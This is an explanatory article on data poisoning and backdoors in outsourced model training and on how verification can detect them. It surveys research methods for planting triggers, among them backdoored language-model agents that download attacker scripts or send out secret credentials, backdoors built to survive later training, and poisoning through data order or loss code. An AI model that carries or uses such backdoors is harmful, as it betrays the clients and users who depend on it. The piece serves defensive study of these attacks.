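# Data poisoning and other training-time attacks on outsourced machine learning, and what verification can detect

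## Outsourced training and who controls what

Outsourced machine learning means paying another party to train a model. The client hands over instructions and often data. The provider trains the model and either returns its weights, a large file of numbers, or sells access to it. Training takes costly hardware and specialist skill, and many organisations have neither. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an education start-up that wants to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to its own teaching material and pays a company with more computing power to do it.

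The start-up did not watch the training, and it cannot find out what happened by reading the weights. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the provider may, for example, have added data that spreads misinformation, planted a political slant that appears only for certain prompts, or saved money by training for less time than agreed. A training-time attack is deliberate interference with the making of a model, as opposed to its later use. Verification is any check on the provider's work, and the verifier may be the client, an outside auditor, a committee or a second provider.

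### What goes into a training run

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. The architecture is the formula: how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. The weights are the numbers. A run begins from initial weights, which are either random or copied from a base model that someone trained earlier (training that starts from a base model is fine-tuning). The software then works through a set of examples in small batches. For each batch it computes the loss, a single number for how far the model's answers fall from the desired ones, and the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. An optimiser moves the weights the other way. In its simplest form the update is

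new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the move. One such update is a training step, and a large run has many thousands of them. A copy of the weights saved along the way is a checkpoint.

The result also depends on the order of the examples, because each training step starts where the last one ended. It depends on the seed too, the number from which the software generates its random choices, such as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. The hardware also has an effect, because computers round as they add, and different chips add the same numbers in different orders. Srivastava and colleagues ran the same software with the same seed on three types of GPU, the processors that do most training, and got different weights from each. Because of this numerical drift, an honest provider cannot promise that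 someone else's repeat of the run will match to the last digit.

A client who wants to hold a provider to an agreement has to write all of this down. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a proposed verification system, begins with a public task description that names the initial checkpoint, the data set, the training policy, the number of steps, the weights that may change and the details another party would need to repeat the run. The provider decides anything the description leaves open. Even a missing random seed can leave room for an attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs one that follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

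### Three outsourcing arrangements

How much the client specifies depends on what it buys. With rented compute, the client specifies everything and pays only for processing power. With a provider's recipe, the client supplies the data, and the provider chooses the method and settings as well as supplying the processing power. With supplied ingredients, some of the data or the base model also comes from the provider or a third party. The table shows the typical division, but real contracts vary.

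| Part of the run | Rented compute | Provider's recipe | Supplied ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Client | Client picks from a menu | Comes with the base model |
| Initial weights | Client | Client picks from a menu | Provider or third party |
| Examples | Client | Client | Partly or wholly provider or third party |
| Order of examples | Client | Provider | Usually provider |
| Loss and optimiser | Client | Provider | Usually provider |
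| Code | Client's script on provider's systems | Provider | Usually provider |
| Seed | Client, if the agreement covers it | Provider | Usually provider |
| Hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Final weights | Client can usually inspect them | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

Tinker, a fine-tuning service, comes close to pure rented compute. According to Thinking Machines' *What is Tinker?*, the client writes the training loop and the loss function in a script that runs on an ordinary computer, and the company's machines do "the exact computation you specified". The script sends data with one command to compute gradients and uses another to update the weights, so the client controls the order of the examples. The client can also download the weights at the end, but cannot see whether the machines computed the gradient it asked for and nothing else. Tinker offers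 models whose developers publish the weights, such as Qwen and Llama, so even here the base model comes from a third party.

Self-serve fine-tuning is the familiar arrangement in which the provider controls the training recipe. The client uploads examples, picks a base model and gets back a customised version. OpenAI is closing its service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their customised models will keep running on OpenAI's systems until the company retires the base models. Customers can examine these models' answers but not their weights.

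Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells all three arrangements. As of December 2026, customers can write their own training loop, use recipes from AWS's in-house scientists, or start from partly trained versions of Amazon's Nova models. AWS also offers to blend the customer's data with data that Amazon has curated, at every stage of training, according to its *Amazon Nova Forge* documentation. Blending helps the model keep general skills while it learns a specialised one, but the model's behaviour then depends partly on examples the customer did not choose.

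A client who downloads a base model can end up in the same position without any training contract. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early account of attacks on outsourced training, treats this client as exposed in much the same way as one who pays for a full training run.

In decentralised computing networks, many participants supply the computation. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) over ordinary internet links, with no approved list of participants. A validator scores each update a participant submits by measuring the loss on a small batch of data before and after applying it. The validator also compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. If the other data improved more, the participant gets a negative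 score, which discourages copying. These scores reward useful updates but do not establish that a participant ran the agreed computation. An update that improves the model on ordinary text could in principle also introduce unwanted behaviour.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split up the work further. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, each holding one slice of the network. By design, no participant has the full weights.

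This part of the market changes quickly. Gensyn's *Verde* page describes a worldwide market in computing power for training, where suppliers range from data centres to MacBook owners, and researchers have often cited the company as an example of decentralised training. By late 2026, Gensyn described itself as a laboratory for "machines that predict the future", and most of its recent announcements were about prediction markets.

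### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding, changing or removing training examples so that the model learns something the client did not want. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs its maker can produce, and the trigger is the pattern in an input that activates it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes "backdoor"-like behaviour more loosely, as a model appearing normal in most cases and changing under specific conditions, which an accident in development could also cause.

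In an example adapted from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank pays a provider to train a model that approves or refuses loans. Customers nearly always ask for round sums. The provider poisons the training data by adding a few hundred invented applications, all from people with poor finances, for amounts ending in 37, and labelled "approve". The trained model handles ordinary applications as well as an honestly trained one would, but it has also learned to approve amounts that end in 37. This learned behavior is the backdoor, and the 37 is the trigger. The provider can now sell the secret to people the bank would otherwise turn down.

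To measure how well this works, someone who knows the trigger can take 200 applications that the model refuses, change each amount to end in 37, and run them again. If the model now approves 190, the attack success rate is 95%. This figure needs a baseline because clean models make mistakes too. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), the trigger in BadBone, a research attack on base models for image recognition, worked 0.10% of the time on one test before anyone had adapted the model, the same rate as on a clean model. After a user adapted the model with prompt learning, a method that takes little compute, the rate was close to 99%.

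Papers on verification also use "attack success rate" for the share of cheating attempts that a check accepts. Su and colleagues report a rate of 0%, meaning that their check caught every attack they tried.

A trigger can be a voice rather than a visible mark. Researchers at Imperial College London altered speech-to-text models so that one person's voice was the trigger, whatever that person said. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) reports that, for one model, about nine in ten attempts succeeded with the voice of the actor Judi Dench, and between half and two-thirds succeeded with the voices of four other actors.

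Poisoning and backdoors often occur together, but either can occur alone. Poisoned data may make a model worse without adding a backdoor, and a backdoor may involve no training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes how Microsoft researchers planted one by editing fewer than ten neurons of a finished model.

### Commitments, hashes and Merkle trees

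Checking a provider's files is of little use if the provider can swap them after learning what the verifier plans to inspect. A commitment prevents this. It is a short digest of a file or value that lets the verifier detect any later change to the original.

The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under the functions in standard use. A provider that publishes the hash of a data set therefore cannot later pass off a different data set as the original.

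A training run may leave thousands of checkpoints, each many gigabytes in size. A Merkle tree lets the provider commit to all of them with one string. With eight checkpoints, the provider hashes each one to get eight leaves. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until the eight hashes become four, then two, then one, called the root. A change to any checkpoint changes its leaf and every hash above it, including the root.

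The tree also lets a verifier check a single checkpoint using only a few hashes. To show that a file is checkpoint 6, the provider supplies the file and three hashes: the one for checkpoint 5, the one that covers 7 and 8, and the one that covers 1 to 4. The verifier hashes the file, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. Doubling the number of checkpoints adds only one supplied hash, so a tree over a million checkpoints needs 20.

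A commitment is no evidence that its contents are trustworthy. A provider can commit to a poisoned data set as easily as to a clean one, or to checkpoints from a run that never took place. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the provider commits to its evidence before a random draw selects which stretches of the run the verifiers will repeat. If the draw came first, the provider could do honest work on those stretches and cheat on the rest.

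### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of error

Computer scientists describe this kind of check as an exchange between a prover, who makes a claim, and a verifier, who accepts or rejects it. In outsourced training, the provider is the prover, and the claim is usually that the delivered weights came from the agreed run. A good check is both complete and sound. Completeness means the verifier always or nearly always accepts an honest prover. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability. A verifier could trivially achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

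Repeating more stretches of a run catches more cheats but also rejects more honest providers. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 of them, picked at random. If numerical drift would make 2 of the 1,000 fail even in an honest run, the chance that the sample contains at least one of these is 1 − (980 × 979)/(1000 × 999), or about 4%, so the verifier wrongly rejects roughly one honest provider in 25. If a cheat has tampered with 10 stretches, and the verifier recognises tampering whenever it repeats one of them, the sample misses all ten about 82% of the time. Su and colleagues give the general formula for the honest case. If R of K stretches would fail and the verifier samples q, the probability of rejection is 1 − C(K−R, q)/C(K, q), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

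The client also has to decide whom to trust to check the training. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a suspicious client turns to a trusted auditor able to repeat the training. The provider must give the auditor the training settings, the architecture and the random choices. If the provider and auditor disagree, a judge with very little computing power resolves the dispute by examining a small part of the run. Su and colleagues instead rely on a committee and assume that most of its members are honest.

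### Process checks and outcome checks

A process check tests whether the provider carried out the agreed training. An outcome check tests whether the delivered model has some property, such as a given accuracy. Passing one does not guarantee passing the other, though people often assume it does.

In Gu and colleagues' account, the client relies on an outcome check. It holds back some examples, measures the returned model's accuracy on them, and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches a preset target. The bank could easily do the same, but the backdoored loan model would pass because hardly any genuine application asks for an amount ending in 37. Su and colleagues point out that a provider may also skip part of the training or insert a narrowly targeted change and still return a model with the expected overall performance.

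Process checks fail differently, because they compare the training run with the agreement and so miss any flaw in what was agreed. If the rows ending in 37 were already in the data the bank supplied, an honest provider would train the backdoor into the model and pass the checks. The same would happen if the client had named a poisoned base model in the contract.

The value of a process check depends heavily on who wrote the specification. With rented compute, the client writes it, and any departure from it is a breach. Goldwasser and colleagues see verified training as a possible defence here, provided that it also covers the random numbers. The verifier could supply these numbers, the provider could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly. The researchers consider the problem much harder when the provider also contributes expertise. A check may then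 show only that the provider followed a procedure it chose itself.

### The record of real incidents

As of early December 2026, no training provider is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a client's model. The evidence that a provider could do so comes from research. Microsoft had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique when Help Net Security reported on it in November. In the Imperial College work, an attacker would need access only during fine-tuning, through a compromised provider, a malicious insider or a poisoned training step. The AI agents that obeyed the forged transcripts in that work moved money only in a simulated bank.

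A provider caught planting a backdoor would presumably lose its customers, which is a real deterrent. It is hard to know how strong this deterrent is, because a well-made backdoor leaves accuracy intact and affects the model's behavior only when someone uses the trigger. A client who tests only accuracy would have little chance of discovering one.

The attacks that have reached people who download models have mostly been ordinary malicious software. In spring 2026, a repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, posed as an OpenAI release and carried a script that stole data from Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) puts its downloads at about 244,000 within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number. A later survey of 3.27 million public repositories by the security specialist Düzgün found five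 malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them, according to the Russian-language report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, after the weights. They had also altered the template that formats users' messages, so that each answer opened with a command to extract and run the program. No one had trained this behaviour into the model.

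In one reported case, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. The text later became part of the training data for DeepSeek's R1 model and gave users a way around the model's guardrails. The attacker was an outsider, and the company training the model was the target.

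## Poisoning the training data

A training provider has the client's data set on its own machines and can poison it directly, whereas Pliny the Liberator could only post text publicly and wait for DeepSeek to collect it.

In the loan example, the provider chose a trigger that rarely appears in genuine inputs and added rows containing that trigger, labeled "approve". It then used ordinary software to train on the clean and poisoned rows together.

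Gu and colleagues first tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, after they checked that this pixel was dark in every normal image. They copied a random share of the training images, added the bright pixel to the copies, changed their labels and put them into the training set. In one version, they wanted the network to classify a marked 3 as a 4, a marked 4 as a 5, and so on. An honestly trained network misclassified 0.50% of ordinary images and the backdoored one misclassified 0.48%. On marked images, the backdoored network gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. The attack still worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set. Adding more of them made the backdoor more reliable but caused more mistakes on ordinary images.

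The researchers then attacked a system that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and it was meant to make the system classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Depending on the sticker, this worked on 90% to 94% of marked stop signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

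Average accuracy on clean photographs was 90.0% for the honest network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones, so a client checking only the average would probably have accepted any of them. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% in the honest network. A client who tested each kind of sign separately might have noticed the low accuracy, but could not have known whether the cause was a backdoor or poor training.

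Simple backdoors in language models can leave similar traces. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares backdoored models with a control that received clean fine-tuning. Accuracy hardly changed on three common benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the change ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. The claim that a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs is therefore often true only of the inputs that someone thought to test.

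### Why training learns both tasks

A network can learn both the client's task and the attacker's without doing either badly. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side. One does the client's task, and the other detects the trigger and overrides the first when the trigger is present. The client has fixed the architecture, so the provider cannot deliver two networks and must train a single set of weights to do both jobs.

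Training finds such weights because the two tasks do not conflict. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, the training software is reducing

total loss = (1 − p) × average loss on clean examples + p × average loss on poisoned examples.

A model that fits only the clean examples still has a high loss on the poisoned ones. Because the trigger appears in exactly the examples with strange labels, the model can fit those too without losing accuracy on the rest.

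A very simple loan model makes this concrete. Suppose the model gives each applicant's finances a score, adds an extra weight b if the amount ends in 37, and turns the total s into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, the gradient for b is

(predicted probability − label) × t,

where the label is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and t is 1 if the amount ends in 37 and 0 if it does not. For an ordinary application t is 0, so the gradient is zero and b does not move.

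Suppose the poisoned rows come from applicants whose finances score −4, and the other weights are held fixed. At first b is 0 and the predicted probability of approval is about 2%. The label is 1, so the gradient is about −0.98. With a learning rate of 1 and one row per training step, the first poisoned row raises b to 0.98. After five such rows b is about 4.2, so the total is above zero and the predicted probability of approval is above 50%. The result is the same however many ordinary applications come between the poisoned rows, because none of them changes b.

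The weights in a real network serve many purposes at once, and none is set aside for amounts ending in 37, so training on clean examples can gradually remove a backdoor. But Gu and colleagues found something close to a set-aside weight in both of their networks. In the digit network, some of the first-layer filters, which are small pattern detectors, were dedicated to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had three groups of neurons in a later layer that became active only when the sticker was present.

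### The outsider and the provider

Two different kinds of attacker can use this method. An outsider can only plant material where a developer may collect it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections, where a stranger can add text to someone else's website. Developers collect only part of the text on the web and then filter it, so the researchers built an analysis called Halflife to estimate how much planted text would get through. They concluded that comments are a possible route into training data.

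Poisoning an image collection can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, puts the cost at about $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

However, the outsider does not know which model will train on its material or what further training will follow, and it cannot test the result before release.

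The provider has none of these problems. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to change the data, the training settings or the weights. For some versions of the digit attack, they had to adjust the learning rate and batch size to get training to work, which an outsider could not have done.

A provider can also use as much poison as it likes and leave the poisoned rows out of any data set it later shows the client. The share p in the formula does not limit the provider, because it can multiply the loss on poisoned examples by any number. It can train several versions, test the trigger on each, and deliver the one that differs least from an honestly trained model. The main thing it lacks is the client's held-out test data, but it only needs to reach the agreed accuracy on that data.

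This freedom lets a provider settle for a weak backdoor. If the 37 works only one time in ten, a fraudster who can submit ten different applications has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the attempts are independent. A weaker backdoor needs a smaller change to the model, which may make it harder to detect with tools such as Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished model for possible triggers.

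Verifying the training by repeating the whole run would expose poison that the provider added, but not an outsider's poison that was already in the agreed data. A spot check could miss the provider's poison too.

### How many examples a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe an outside attacker's task as controlling some percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be safer simply because they train on more text.

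*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing power, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

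They trained the model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, a behaviour that was harmless and easy to measure. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

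The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The backdoor also took hold at about the same point in training at every size, especially with 500 documents.

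The researchers then tested whether it matters how the poison is spread out. Because training from scratch is expensive, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the density of the poison (10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a poisoned batch) and its spacing (a poisoned batch at every training step, every second step or every fifth). Neither made much difference compared with the total number of poisoned examples used in training.

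The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into each batch. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, and that packing the same examples into fewer batches gives it fewer updates. An outsider whose few documents land at random in a huge data set would rarely have two in the same batch anyway.

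In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, showed the same pattern.

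These results mean that a large data set cannot be relied on to dilute poison until it is harmless. They do not show that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor, because Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and did not give their pretrained models the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. They left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that even the largest of these models was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that producing gibberish is very different from secretly sending out a user's data.

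### From gibberish to harmful commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both the harmful behaviour and the further training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built command-line agents, which are language models whose output a computer runs as commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, one fixed command in the model would give the attacker lasting control over the victim's machine.

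The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. All later training used clean data and had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which here rewarded the model for completing command-line tasks correctly.

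The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The second is more worrying because someone working at that company could set it off by accident, with no further action from the attacker. It also worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents.

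| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are attack success rates after all three stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. A rate of 92.7% on that measure could mean an average chance as low as about 8% on a single try. The researchers argue that the measure is appropriate because a working agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for judging danger, but it makes the figures hard to compare with those in other studies, which usually count single tries.

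The poisoned agents never produced the harmful command on ordinary command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on the test prompts with the trigger removed. They scored within one point of clean models on general benchmarks.

The form of the poison mattered a great deal. Earlier attacks used sample conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and responds with the harmful output. Hu and colleagues compared these with ordinary-looking technical documents that state a link between the trigger and the command. At 4 billion parameters, with the company-name trigger, the documents gave the 92.7% in the table and the sample conversations only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that a stated fact is harder for later training to overwrite than a pattern of response. Such documents are also harder to filter out, because they contain no suspicious conversation to look for.

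The attack became much weaker with less poison when Hu and colleagues tested it on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string. The agent produced the command on 20.0% of prompts at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The researchers ran each level only once and think the rate was higher at 0.0005% than at 0.01% by chance. Even 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, had little effect, so a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to need much more poison, at least with this trigger. The experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for such behaviour, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

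Larger models were easier to backdoor in every setting Hu and colleagues tried. But their largest model had 4 billion parameters, fewer than the largest in the gibberish study. They expect the result to extend to commercial models, but say nobody has tested this yet.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A client often trains a delivered model further, for example on its own private data, and this sometimes removes what the provider added. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to switch to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

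How much of a backdoor survives later training depends partly on which weights that training changes. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean photographs to recognise Swedish signs. As was common practice, they replaced only the last layers and kept the earlier ones, which held the neurons that detected the sticker. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the sticker. A network retrained from an American model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers multiplied the weights feeding the sticker-detecting neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on clean signs.

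In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training removed a backdoor that was easy to plant. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. In a test with a lower poisoning rate of 0.5%, the researchers followed the poisoned fine-tuning with clean preference training. A separate model then gave similar scores to answers to triggered and ordinary prompts at all three model sizes, so the backdoor no longer had a visible effect.

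This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose company-name backdoor stood at 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning in the largest model. The content of the clean training may explain part of the difference. The preference data in the first case dealt with harmful requests, as did the backdoor, whereas Hu and colleagues' preference data had little to do with running commands. But their reinforcement learning did involve running commands and still left the backdoor in place, so this cannot be the whole explanation. When the poison was added may also matter, since Hu and colleagues put theirs into the first and longest stage of training.

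In their experiments, the backdoor hardly worked before fine-tuning, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, which activated the backdoor. A client who tested the base model for this behaviour could therefore find nothing, then activate the backdoor through its own fine-tuning.

An attacker who controls the training can prepare for the client's clean-up. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) compares an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter agent with one designed to survive further training. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 40%, while the persistent one still succeeded 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not help, and the rates ended at 44% and 81%. On a 3-billion-parameter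 model, the final rates were 55% and 74%. Each figure comes from only 100 triggered inputs, so small differences mean little, but the gap at 7 billion is large. More clean training is thus a poor remedy against a provider, who can simulate the client's likely training before handing over the model.

### A cheap backdoor in a coding model

Anyone who can fine-tune an open model and upload the result is in the provider's position, and this no longer takes much money. The security company ProjectDiscovery describes its own demonstration in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026). An "abliterated" model is one whose maker has edited the weights to remove its tendency to refuse requests. According to *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026), more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and some have millions of downloads. Most come from individuals,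 and their users already expect the weights to differ from the original, so they can't check a model by matching its hash to the original's.

ProjectDiscovery used poisoned fine-tuning examples to backdoor a 7-billion-parameter open model, then ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The total cost was under $50. On all 50 test prompts with the trigger, the agent sent the project's secret credentials to a server that the researchers controlled. The model made the correct choice on all 50 prompts without the trigger. The sample is small, and a backdoor that worked 94% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 50 triggered prompts.

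The company had first tried a simpler version on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Poisoning the agent took more examples, though still not many, because it had longer instructions and more tools. This fits the idea that the number needed depends on how complicated the behaviour is.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the software company Semgrep, reached a similar result a few months earlier. She got an open model to write code with a serious security hole by training it on ten poisoned examples, as Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) reports. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100.

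## Tampering that leaves the data set unchanged

The backdoors in the previous section came from bad training examples. Researchers have also planted backdoors without changing the data set, by manipulating the order of the examples, the training code, the architecture or the finished weights. The provider may control all of these, so a client cannot rule out backdoors just by publishing a hash of its data set and requiring the provider to show that it trained on exactly those files.

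### The order of the examples

The order of the training examples can affect the result even in a model with a single weight w. Example A pulls w towards 1, with gradient w − 1, and example B pulls it towards −1, with gradient w + 1. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, training on A first moves w to 0.5, and B then moves it to −0.25. Training on B first moves w to −0.5, and A then moves it to 0.25. The later example has more influence, which is one reason to shuffle the data.

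*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) measured how much damage an attacker can do by reordering the training examples. The attacker ranked the examples by loss and rearranged them, for instance from lowest to highest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an honestly trained network classified 90.5% of test images correctly. Changing only the order of the batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Moving images between batches did far more damage. The network then reached its best accuracy, 26% to 31%, during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting examples. After that, it did little better than guessing.

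The effect was weaker on a set of news articles. Reordering the batches made almost no difference there, but moving articles between batches cut accuracy from 90.9% to as low as 56.5%.

A client would notice most of these losses, but a backdoor is harder to spot. To plant one, the attacker makes a poisoned batch P but never trains on it. It searches the client's own data for a clean batch C that has nearly the same gradient:

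choose C to minimise ‖gradient on C − gradient on P‖,

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of the difference across all the weights. A training step depends on the examples only through their gradient, so training on C moves the weights almost as P would have. Every example in C is genuine and has its correct label. Shumailov and colleagues found suitable batches simply by drawing 300 at random and keeping the closest match.

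In the experiments, a network was trained normally for ten passes through CIFAR-10 and then given batches chosen in this way. Most models learned the backdoor within three to five of these batches. With a trigger that covered the whole image, the best attack success rate was 91% when the attacker could compute gradients on the model itself and 68% when it had to use a substitute model. Ordinary poisoning reached 99%. In the 91% case, accuracy on clean images was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% for honest training. But the results varied widely with the attacker's target class, and a second trigger, made of nine white lines, worked at most 34% of the time with access to the model and 18% without, compared with 10% for guessing.

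A provider has access to the model, so the higher figures apply. But this attack is less reliable than poisoning, partly because it needs clean examples that happen to push the weights in the direction the provider wants. In the simple loan model from the previous section, only applications ending in 37 move the weight b, so a provider restricted to clean data could only repeat the few genuine, approved applications that end in 37.

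Few later papers study this attack. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) moved the idea into augmentation, the software that makes random variations of training images during a run, and beat the ordering attack's best result by 5.2%. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) explained mathematically why a hostile order slows training, and noted that most optimiser software never checks that the order is random. Order can matter for language models too. In *Attack via Overfitting* (2025), shuffling ten fine-tuning examples weakened an existing attack on a model's safety training. As of December 2026, however, nobody seems to have published a test of the ordering backdoor on a large language model.

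A verifier could detect this attack from the data order, the part of the training record that lists the examples in each batch. The backdoor version repeats some examples and leaves out others, so the verifier could catch it by counting how often each example appears. A pure reordering would pass that count, so the verifier would have to compare the list with the order that the agreed seed generates. Replaying the training from the provider's list would not by itself catch either version, because the same bad order leads to the same bad model. The client therefore needs the order or the seed fixed before training starts.

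### The code that computes the loss

A provider can also keep the data and its order intact and change what the software does with each batch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that computes the loss. In the loan example, their method would work as follows. The code takes a batch of genuine applications and computes the loss as usual. It then copies the applications in memory, changes the amounts to end in 37, labels the copies "approve" and computes a second loss on them. Finally it returns

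loss = α₀ × loss on the real batch + α₁ × loss on the altered copies,

and the rest of the software trains on this number as if it were the ordinary loss. The model learns from poisoned examples that never appear in any file.

The researchers assumed an outside attacker who secretly adds code to a shared software library and never sees the data or the model. This attacker cannot tune α₀ and α₁ by trial and error, as a provider could, so the code computes them during training from the gradients of the two losses.

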